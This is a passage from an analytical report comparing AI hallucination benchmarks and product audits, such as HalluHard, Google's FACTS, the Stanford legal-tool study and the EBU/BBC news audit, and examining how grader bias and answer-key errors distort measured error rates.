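Google wrote the questions, Gemini models do most of the grading, and a Gemini model came first. Cheng and colleagues took some sensible precautions, such as keeping about half of the questions private, using GPT-5 as a second judge for grounding, and checking that a mixed panel of Gemini, OpenAI and xAI graders ranked models the same way on the memory test. For the search test, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which if anything makes the test harder for Gemini models.

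A subtler weakness of the memory test is that it includes only questions for which Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, had found an answer that a Wikipedia page supported. People then checked those answers and corrected some, but they never saw the questions for which Gemini had found no such answer. This might favour Gemini models a little, but it is unlikely to explain a 20-point lead over GPT-5.

### HalluHard: three turns, with citations

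FACTS asks one question at a time, and most of its answers are short. HalluHard is closer to how a professional might use a chatbot. Fan and colleagues, who work at European universities and research institutes, published it in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault wants a witness to testify that, the night before, the mechanic had talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court should admit the testimony.

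After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question, and then a second one. The instructions tell the tested model each time to cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues then check the answers in four steps:

1. A language model picks out individual claims that come with a citation. Fan and colleagues check up to five per answer.
2. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, searches the web for the cited source and retrieves the full text where it can, including PDFs.
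3. It decides whether the source exists and matches the citation.
4. It decides whether the source supports everything in the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. Checking the full text matters because a model can cite a real paper but invent its contents, and a grader given only search snippets may miss this.

Code rarely comes with citations, so for programming questions the grader checks for invented packages, imports and functions instead, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

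The main results, as hallucination rates in per cent, are as follows. Lower is better.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

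The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases". A case is a cited claim in three of the subjects and a whole answer in the fourth, so the figure averages per-claim rates with a per-answer rate. The chance that an answer contains at least one failure is much higher. If an answer has five cited claims and each has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 83%.

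These rates are high partly by design. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, which models are unlikely to know well. The grading is also strict, so a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. In one case, the grader rejected a citation because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. Some of the claims counted as hallucinated must therefore be true but imperfectly sourced.

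Unlike the other tests, the multi-turn format shows how hallucination rates change during a conversation. On law, research and medicine, rates rose in later turns because earlier mistakes stayed in the context and the models sometimes built on them. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later. In programming, rates fell in later turns. Those conversations started with a broad request and narrowed to fixing one function, which leaves fewer opportunities to make things up.

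### Does search remove the problem?

Web search nearly eliminates errors on short questions with one answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking on SimpleQA with web search, and about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room to improve. OpenAI's own tests of long answers on well-documented topics are also encouraging. On FActScore's biography prompts, GPT-5 Thinking got 3.7% of its claims wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it.

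Results are worse on harder questions. Hacks/Hackers argued from the FACTS scores that all models do much better when they can search, but the search and memory tests use different questions, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of searching. Cheng and colleagues give one comparison on the same questions, a set that required two steps, such as finding the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. Later models are much better at searching, but access to search doesn't guarantee correct answers.

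HalluHard is the best test of the employee's defence because it runs the same models on the same questions with and without search. Search cut the average hallucination rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That supports the employee's point that a closed-book score overstates how often a product with search is wrong. But even with search, the average rates were still 30% for Opus 4.5 and 38% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

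Search made no detectable difference in two cases. GPT-5.2's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be chance, given about 1,500 claims in the first case and 600 answers in the second.

A breakdown for the research questions shows what search fixes. Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source failed to check out. Subtracting that from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source for something it doesn't support:

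| Model | Source failed | Real source, unsupported claim | Not counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search got rid of most of the bad references for both models. GPT-5.2 still misreported a real source in nearly half of its claims, almost the same share as without search. That share held steady partly because GPT-5.2 cited more real sources when it could search. Among only the claims with a real source, the share it misreported fell from about 66% to 49%. Opus 4.5 misreported real sources in a smaller share of all its claims with search than without.

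Citing a real paper for a result it doesn't contain is arguably worse for users than citing a paper that doesn't exist. Users can find out in seconds that a paper doesn't exist, but they have to read a real one to discover that the claimed result is missing, and a working link makes them less likely to check.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models struggle. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available only as PDFs. The models also chose different sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias, which are easy to read, while GPT-5.2 more often went to the papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from relying on easier sources, and a researcher might not want that. A product that can open PDFs could do considerably better than either model did here.

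These results are much worse than OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained an error when it ran the model with search on ChatGPT queries. On HalluHard's legal questions, 35.6% of the same model's claims failed. If each answer made five independent claims, about 89% of answers would contain a failure. No single difference explains a gap that large. OpenAI used ordinary queries, gave the model its highest reasoning setting and looked for factual errors. HalluHard used specialist questions and the default medium setting, and required the cited source to support the whole claim. OpenAI's figure is a better guide to casual use, but a lawyer who needs to trust the citations would learn more from HalluHard's.

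### Where the rankings agree

Three models from late 2025 appear in all of these tests:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, new set: hallucinated summaries (lower is better) | 13.6% | 15.1% | over 10% |
| FACTS grounding: accurate answers | 69.0% | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| FACTS search: correct answers | 83.8% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| FACTS memory: correct answers | 76.4% | 55.8% | 29.0% |
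| HalluHard, no search: hallucination rate (lower is better) | 61.9% | 64.8% | 65.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro matches or beats GPT-5 in every comparison. It leads by 20 points when the models answer from memory, but the two are close on both Vectara and FACTS when they have a document to work from. Google's launch claims about factual accuracy therefore hold up for answers from memory, but give little reason to choose Gemini 3 Pro for summarising.

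The tests also show that a model's accuracy from memory is a poor predictor of its performance with search. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31% of the FACTS memory questions correctly, far behind GPT-5. With search, it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on FACTS and hallucinated less than GPT-5.2 Thinking on HalluHard, though GPT-5.2 was much better at programming. A buyer choosing a research assistant by accuracy from memory alone could easily have picked the wrong model.

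Within each developer's range, larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. With little or no reasoning and no search, the rate was 85% for GPT-5 nano, 76% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for GPT-5. On Vectara's summaries, however, a light model ranked first. Small models have less knowledge to draw on, which hurts when they have to supply facts but may help when they have to summarize a document without adding any.

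Even tests that both include faithfulness can produce different rankings. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* evaluated 37 models in Chinese on both factual and faithful hallucination, and ranked GPT-5 Thinking first. On Vectara's new set, GPT-5 ranked far below the top. The tests differ in language, tasks and graders, so neither result disproves the other.

These tests help check the baselines behind OpenAI's claims about its own progress. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less than GPT-5 Thinking on HalluHard without search, 53.8% against 64.8%, so the newer model was better on outsiders' questions too. But the 30% reduction OpenAI advertised was measured against GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5 on all four FACTS tests, by 15 points on search and almost 20 on grounding. Differences in settings may explain some of that, but it is further evidence that the 30% reduction looked better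 because GPT-5.1 was a weak baseline.

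## Audits of AI products as people use them

In most of the tests so far, testers put questions to a model under settings they chose. Customers use a finished product, with its own instructions, search tools and databases, and the seller can change any of these without renaming the product. Some auditors therefore test the product itself, usually by typing questions into it and having people judge the replies.

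### Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

The closest match between an advertised claim and an outside audit comes from American legal research. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated the field, launched AI tools that search a legal database and use a language model to write an answer from the documents they find. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote the companies' advertising, which neither company backed with published evidence. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoids hallucinations by relying on "the trusted content within Westlaw", its main database.

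Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, put together 202 questions:

- 80 were general research questions, some from bar exams.
- 70 were about points where courts disagree or the law has changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

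The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't keep only the ones that made the tools fail. They pasted each question into each product and marked the answers by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left key points uncited. It was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source doesn't support. Another person independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original marks 85% of the time.

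The last column of this table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time.

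Answer length explains part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate, since its answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long, with the same number of errors per word, its rate would have been about 26%, so length might account for roughly half the gap. The tools also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

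LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations is harder to refute than it looks. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the link opened a real document. A lawyer could easily have read the advertisement as promising much more, though LexisNexis later wrote that "our promise is not perfection".

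### How the sellers responded

Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports the company's objection that this product isn't meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the study quoted an executive's claim that hallucinations were down "to nearly zero" without noting that he was talking about the Westlaw tool. Both complaints were fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and Magesh and colleagues ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

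LexisNexis replied that its own analysis suggested a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April had fixed many of the problems. It also promoted the study on its website, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, because Lexis+ AI had outperformed its rival's product.

In June, Thomson Reuters announced that its internal tests of the Westlaw tool showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. The Stanford study had measured 42%. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise that figure only to 67%, so the treatment of incomplete answers can't explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from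 easier questions in the company's tests, or from graders who accepted a correct conclusion with a faulty citation, but the company's statement doesn't give outsiders enough detail to tell which.

Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and don't present 33% as the rate lawyers see in practice, since only the sellers know what customers ask. But hard questions are a poor defence of a claim to avoid hallucinations altogether, because a few clear failures are enough to refute such a claim. Even by the company's own figure, one answer in ten was inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless most of those answers were merely incomplete.

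### Later audits of legal tools

The rates in that study are out of date. The peer-reviewed version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), kept the 2024 measurements, and both companies have since released new products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to August 2025. No outside audit of similar scope appears to have covered either one. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), but one case doesn't show how often such errors reach the courts.

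The evaluation company Vals AI has come closest to repeating the exercise. For its *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 questions typical of everyday practice, and lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. It tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. The specialist products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%. On the overall score, which also counts the quality of sources and presentation, the AI products got 74–78% and the lawyers 69%.

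The human comparison is valuable because it shows whether lawyers fall short too. It may be a little unfair to the lawyers, whose shorter answers sometimes lost marks for omitting parts of the reference answer. The 80% is an average mark that includes partial credit, so the other 20% is not a hallucination rate, and the result doesn't show that legal tools are now twice as accurate as Westlaw's was in 2024.

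A bigger weakness is that sellers decide whether to take part and can withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major seller took the test and then didn't want its results made public. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from an earlier Vals AI study, saying that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. The sellers may have had honest reasons, but those with bad scores have more cause to withdraw, so the published average is likely to overstate how well the industry's products perform. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

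Thomson Reuters has kept testing its own product, CoCounsel. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Alexander, a vice president at the company, describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks from the company's benchmark. Alexander is right that tests should resemble legal work, but the seller still chose the tasks. With only 50 of them, a 90% success rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

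Researchers who can't get into the commercial products sometimes build their own. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined standard search methods with several language models and tested them on European data protection law. Their best system, which used GPT-5, wrote about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, meaning that the evidence contradicted them or failed to support them, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. Counting only contradicted claims, the rates were 0.9% and 10.7%. (Their results on a French-language civil code deserve less weight. There, the narrower count for the same system came out higher than the broader one, which the definitions don't allow.)

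### News answers, and what the 45% counts

The largest audit of consumer chatbots tested their answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two media organisations tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. The test used 30 core news questions, according to Radiodays Europe.

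Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. In one example, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death.

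The 45% covers every kind of significant fault, so it is not a hallucination rate. The EBU and BBC guide to the faults journalists found includes refusing a legitimate question and taking an inappropriate or overconfident tone. An entirely accurate answer could still fail because it didn't show where the information came from.

If every answer with a major accuracy problem is among the 45%, then 25% of all answers had significant faults but no major inaccuracy, so more than half of the "failed" answers failed for some other reason. Sourcing and accuracy problems add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both. The 20% figure is the closest to a factual error rate, but it counts responses rather than claims and covers only major errors, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's claim-level figures.

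Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini's rate is weak evidence of whether its facts were right, but poor sourcing makes those facts hard for readers to check.

The EBU and BBC report notes improvements since a BBC study published in February 2025, but warns that its own multi-publisher results can't be compared directly with that study's. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the EBU and BBC study, says the EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeating the same questions with the same marking would make the research far more useful for checking a claim that a new model makes fewer errors than an old one.

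### Finding the source of a quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a much narrower skill in March 2025. Its researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search products to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, presents the results.

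*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the products were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty. That headline could easily mislead readers who miss the qualification "when they cite sources". The test shows that these products were bad at tracing a passage to its origin, but not that 60% of what they tell people about the news is false. The result counts more against claims that built-in citations make an answer easy to verify than against any claim about factual accuracy.

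### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories that are circulating in the news. It bases every question on a false story from its own database of debunked claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

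The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text, gives the share of non-responses as 31% in 2024 and zero in 2025. If the remaining responses were all debunks, the same results look quite different:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
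| Debunked the falsehood | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, out of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The share of questions that produced a falsehood nearly doubled, but the share that produced a correction also rose. Among the answers chatbots gave, the failure rate rose by about a third, much less than the headline increase.

The scores for individual products are based on few questions. The Decoder reports failure rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025. If NewsGuard used 30 questions, the smallest number that can produce both rates, Claude failed three and Gemini failed five, so first and second place differed by two answers.

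NewsGuard now publishes the test quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The stories change with each edition and the list of chatbots had grown by one, so the fall from 35% may or may not reflect better models.

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR ran a related test with NewsGuard and published the method in detail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard entered all 30 questions into six chatbots with web access, and NPR marked the replies. A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately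 and reached the right conclusion.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The other quarter includes muddled replies as well as clear failures. Meta AI, for example, wrongly attributed a false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" responses contained useful context, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second point is right, but it applies equally to the difficult prompts that developers choose for their own announcements.

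NPR also examined how people would have fared without a chatbot, by checking whether the first page of ordinary search results contained any relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood. Compared with the search engines, the chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries above the search results did so more often. Few factuality tests include such a comparison, but it matters because a product that fails on some of these questions may still be an improvement on what people used before.

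### How much an audit can settle

These audits test the products people use, and human experts can spot errors that an automated grader might miss, such as citing a real case that a higher court has overruled. That work is slow, so samples are small. If an audit puts 30 questions to each product, a measured error rate of 30% has a margin of about 16 points either way. With 200 questions, the margin is about 6 points. The EBU and BBC had several hundred answers per assistant, but most were presumably responses to variations on the same 30 questions, so they cover a narrower range of news than answers to several hundred different questions would.

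Samples of this size can confirm a large improvement only if errors were common to begin with. Suppose a developer announces 52.5% fewer wrong answers. If the rate fell from 20% to 9.5%, an audit with 200 questions for each version would probably detect the change, since the difference is three times its standard error. If it fell from 2% to 0.95%, the difference would be smaller than one standard error, and the audit would need well over a thousand questions per version. Choosing hard questions raises the error rate and makes differences easier to detect, but the results are then less representative of ordinary use.

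Products also change faster than auditors can publish. The EBU and BBC judged answers in June and July 2025, and Vals AI collected answers in July. Both audits were published in October, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so neither can confirm or refute OpenAI's claims about it. The product names listed in an audit can also be out of date. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists "ChatGPT-5.2" among the products tested, although OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default that month.

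Companies sometimes change how their products respond to the specific questions an auditor shows them. After NPR sent Microsoft its failed queries, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its responses. Users who ask those questions will benefit, but repeating the test with the same questions would exaggerate the overall improvement. A new set of equally difficult questions would be fairer, though harder to write.

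Auditors can also have interests of their own. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity. NewsGuard's business depends on concern about falsehoods. These interests are a reason to look closely at how the auditors chose the questions and marked the answers, but not to dismiss the results. NPR's finding that chatbots did "surprisingly well" was not the one that would most help a company selling protection against misinformation.

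## How reliable the tests themselves are

A measured error rate includes the test's mistakes as well as the model's. Graders misjudge answers, and answer keys contain errors. Most of these faults affect all models in roughly the same way, so they distort the rates more than the rankings. But some shift the rates by more than the improvements developers announce.

### What 75% agreement shows

For the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI checked its grader by asking people to judge claims the grader had already judged. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so OpenAI took the result as a reason to trust the grader.

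The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sampled claims were wrong. In the GPT-5 tests, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims wrong. If people would have marked 10% wrong, a useless grader that approved every claim would agree with them 90% of the time.

A 75% agreement rate between the grader and people doesn't fit an ordinary sample of claims. It means they disagreed on 25 of every 100 claims. If the grader marked 10 of the 100 wrong, at most 10 of the disagreements were claims that only the grader marked wrong, so at least 15 were claims that only people marked wrong. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people. OpenAI's sample probably contained many more claims that the grader had marked wrong, which would be a sensible way to test a grader. If the grader and people each marked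 half the claims wrong, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 75% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

OpenAI's argument about the disagreements is plausible, since a model with web access can check the hundredth dull claim as carefully as the first. But OpenAI settled the disagreements itself and doesn't report how many it decided in the grader's favor. That number could change the error rate a lot. For example, if the grader marked 50 of 100 claims wrong and people correctly judged 25 of those to be true, half of the grader's "errors" would be false alarms, and gpt-5-thinking's real claim-level error rate would be closer to 2% than to the published 4.5%.

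The check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted from the answers, so it couldn't catch errors in sentences the grader had skipped. OpenAI doesn't report how often two people agreed with each other. In the Stanford audit of legal research tools, a second human marker agreed with the first 85% of the time, so 75% may not be far below what people achieve on difficult material.

These doubts apply much more to the error rates themselves than to large reductions in them. The grader found errors in 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. For the two models to be equally accurate, the grader would have to catch gpt-5-thinking's errors only about a third as often as o3's, which is very unlikely. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5's responses contained an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, and a reduction that small could arise just because the grader was slightly more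 lenient towards the newer model's style.

### How good is Vectara's detector?

Vectara's leaderboard uses HHEM, a small classifier, to check summaries, whereas OpenAI uses a large model with web access. Vectara's researchers have criticized this kind of detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, they give the limitations of existing detection methods as their reason for building FaithJudge, and report that its human-labelled examples substantially improve automated grading.

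The FaithBench paper (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on summaries about which popular detectors had disagreed. Even the best were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. These were the hardest cases, so accuracy on an ordinary set of summaries should be much higher.

In Vectara's own results on the new set of articles, HHEM flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so at most about 3% of that model's summaries were false alarms. False alarms at that rate could explain only a small part of GPT-5's 15.1%. They could explain more if HHEM is more likely to wrongly flag GPT-5's style of writing, and DeepSeek R1's borderline scores suggest that style does matter. A leaderboard built on one detector is therefore more trustworthy for large gaps, or for models that write alike, than for small gaps between models with very different styles.

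### Do graders favour their own family?

Google's FACTS tests rely mostly on Gemini models for grading, and OpenAI has used o3 to grade both o3 and its successor. A grader may score its own text, or text from related models, too leniently.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested whether models favour their own answers when grading. They compared models' ratings with human ratings of the same answers, to separate bias from real differences in quality. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers, including factual ones. They found that much of the apparent favouritism of strong models was justified, because their answers were better. Unjustified favouritism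 appeared mainly when the grader had itself answered the question wrongly, and it shrank when the grader reasoned at length before judging.

Grader bias is probably a bigger problem for some tests than for others. A grader with a reference answer, as in AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA, mostly checks whether two short phrases mean the same thing. Without a reference answer, a grader checking the claims in a long answer can repeat the mistakes of the model it is grading. Web access helps, but not if both models rely on the same inaccurate page.

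A common remedy for graders favouring their own developer's models is to use graders from several developers. Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, where the judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But only one judge from the panel makes each decision, so the panel reduces the bias without removing it. If each judge favoured its own family by 6 points, models from those three developers would still gain about 2 points on average over models from Meta or xAI, which have no judge on the panel. For AA-Omniscience, the firm uses only one grader, which was a Google model until August 2026 and has been an OpenAI model since then.

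### What happened when the grader changed

On August 6, Artificial Analysis replaced its grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and kept the questions the same. This change is the closest thing to an experiment on how much the grader matters.

Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) had reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, meaning that the model answered wrongly on half the questions it didn't get right. After the change, the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues created gave Opus 5 an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. Its wrong answers were therefore 61 − 37 = 24% of all questions, and its hallucination rate was 24 / 39, or about 62%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the rate rose by between 8 and 15 points.

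The new grader is the most likely main cause of the rise in Opus 5's hallucination rate, but the test setup may also have changed. The launch test let an older model, Opus 4.8, take over some questions. The later leaderboard entry doesn't mention this for Opus 5, although it does for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had a lower hallucination rate, so if Artificial Analysis reran the test without it, that could account for part of the rise.

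A jump like this can occur when only a small share of answers change category. If accuracy was 61% under both graders, wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 24% of all questions, a difference of about 270 of the 6,000 questions. The effect on the hallucination rate is larger because its denominator excludes correct answers. For a model with 61% accuracy, moving 1% of all questions from "partially correct" or "not attempted" to "incorrect" raises the rate by 2.6 percentage points. At 80% accuracy, the same change would raise it by 5 points, so the rate becomes more sensitive to the grader as models improve.

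Artificial Analysis said its update had a small effect on scores, with most models moving by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. Hallucination rates could still have changed a lot, because avoiding hallucination made up only 4% of the index at the time. A 12-point rise in the hallucination rate would lower a model's index score by about half a point. Opus 5's index score rose from 61 to 63 after the update, which also changed the grading of other tests.

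The firm's published evidence doesn't settle which grader was right. The firm chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment, but published no figure for that agreement with the announcement. Its methodology mentions human validation on two other tests, one of expert questions and one of reasoning over long documents. In both, the grader only has to decide whether an answer is correct. In AA-Omniscience, it also has to distinguish wrong answers from partial answers and abstentions, and the hallucination rate depends heavily on how it does this. Good agreement with humans on the simpler task doesn't show that Luna makes these distinctions well.

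Ordinary error bars would not have shown the apparent effect of the new grader. With 6,000 questions, the sampling margin on Opus 5's hallucination rate was about 2 points either way, much smaller than that effect. A reader who compared Opus 4.8's July rate of 36% with Opus 5's rate on the August leaderboard would see a rise of 26 points, but the two models were only 14 points apart under the same grader.

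Still, the change is too small to account for the gap in April, when GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 36%. Adding 15 points to Claude's rate and nothing to GPT-5.5's would leave a gap of 35 points.

Nobody outside the firm can easily go back and check, either. Artificial Analysis had already changed AA-Omniscience's grader once, in the first half of 2026, because Google was retiring the original. Any test graded by a commercial model, including the developers' own tests, has this problem.

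### Errors in the answer key

A perfect grader would still give wrong marks if the reference answers were wrong. To estimate how often this happens in SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of its questions after two others had agreed on each answer. The third person's answers matched 94.4% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the other 5.6% and attributed half of them to faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradict each other, which led to its estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Google's researchers cited incorrect and noisy reference answers as a main reason for creating SimpleQA Verified.

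An answer key that is wrong on 3% of questions is a minor problem when models get half the questions wrong, as they did in 2024, but a serious one when they get nearly everything right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions perfectly, but the key is wrong on three. The grader will report 97% accuracy, which is close to the true figure. But the hallucination rate is the share of questions not marked correct that count as wrong answers, and here that is 3 / 3, or 100%.

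Testers who select difficult questions also tend to select faulty ones. Suppose 2 out of 100 candidate questions have wrong answers in the key, and a strong model correctly answers 80% of the rest. If the tester keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, about 20 sound questions and both faulty ones remain, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to about 9%. OpenAI chose most of SimpleQA's questions because they had made a model hallucinate, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it prepared version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

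Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions in that update, though it doesn't say how many. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had also fixed errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long documents.

The results for Gemini 4 Argon give some reassurance about version 1.1's answer key. Argon answered about half the questions, and the grader marked about 4% of those answers wrong. Unless Argon happened to repeat errors in the answer key, no more than about 4% of the key's answers to those questions can be wrong. The key could have a higher error rate on the questions Argon declined, which are probably more obscure.

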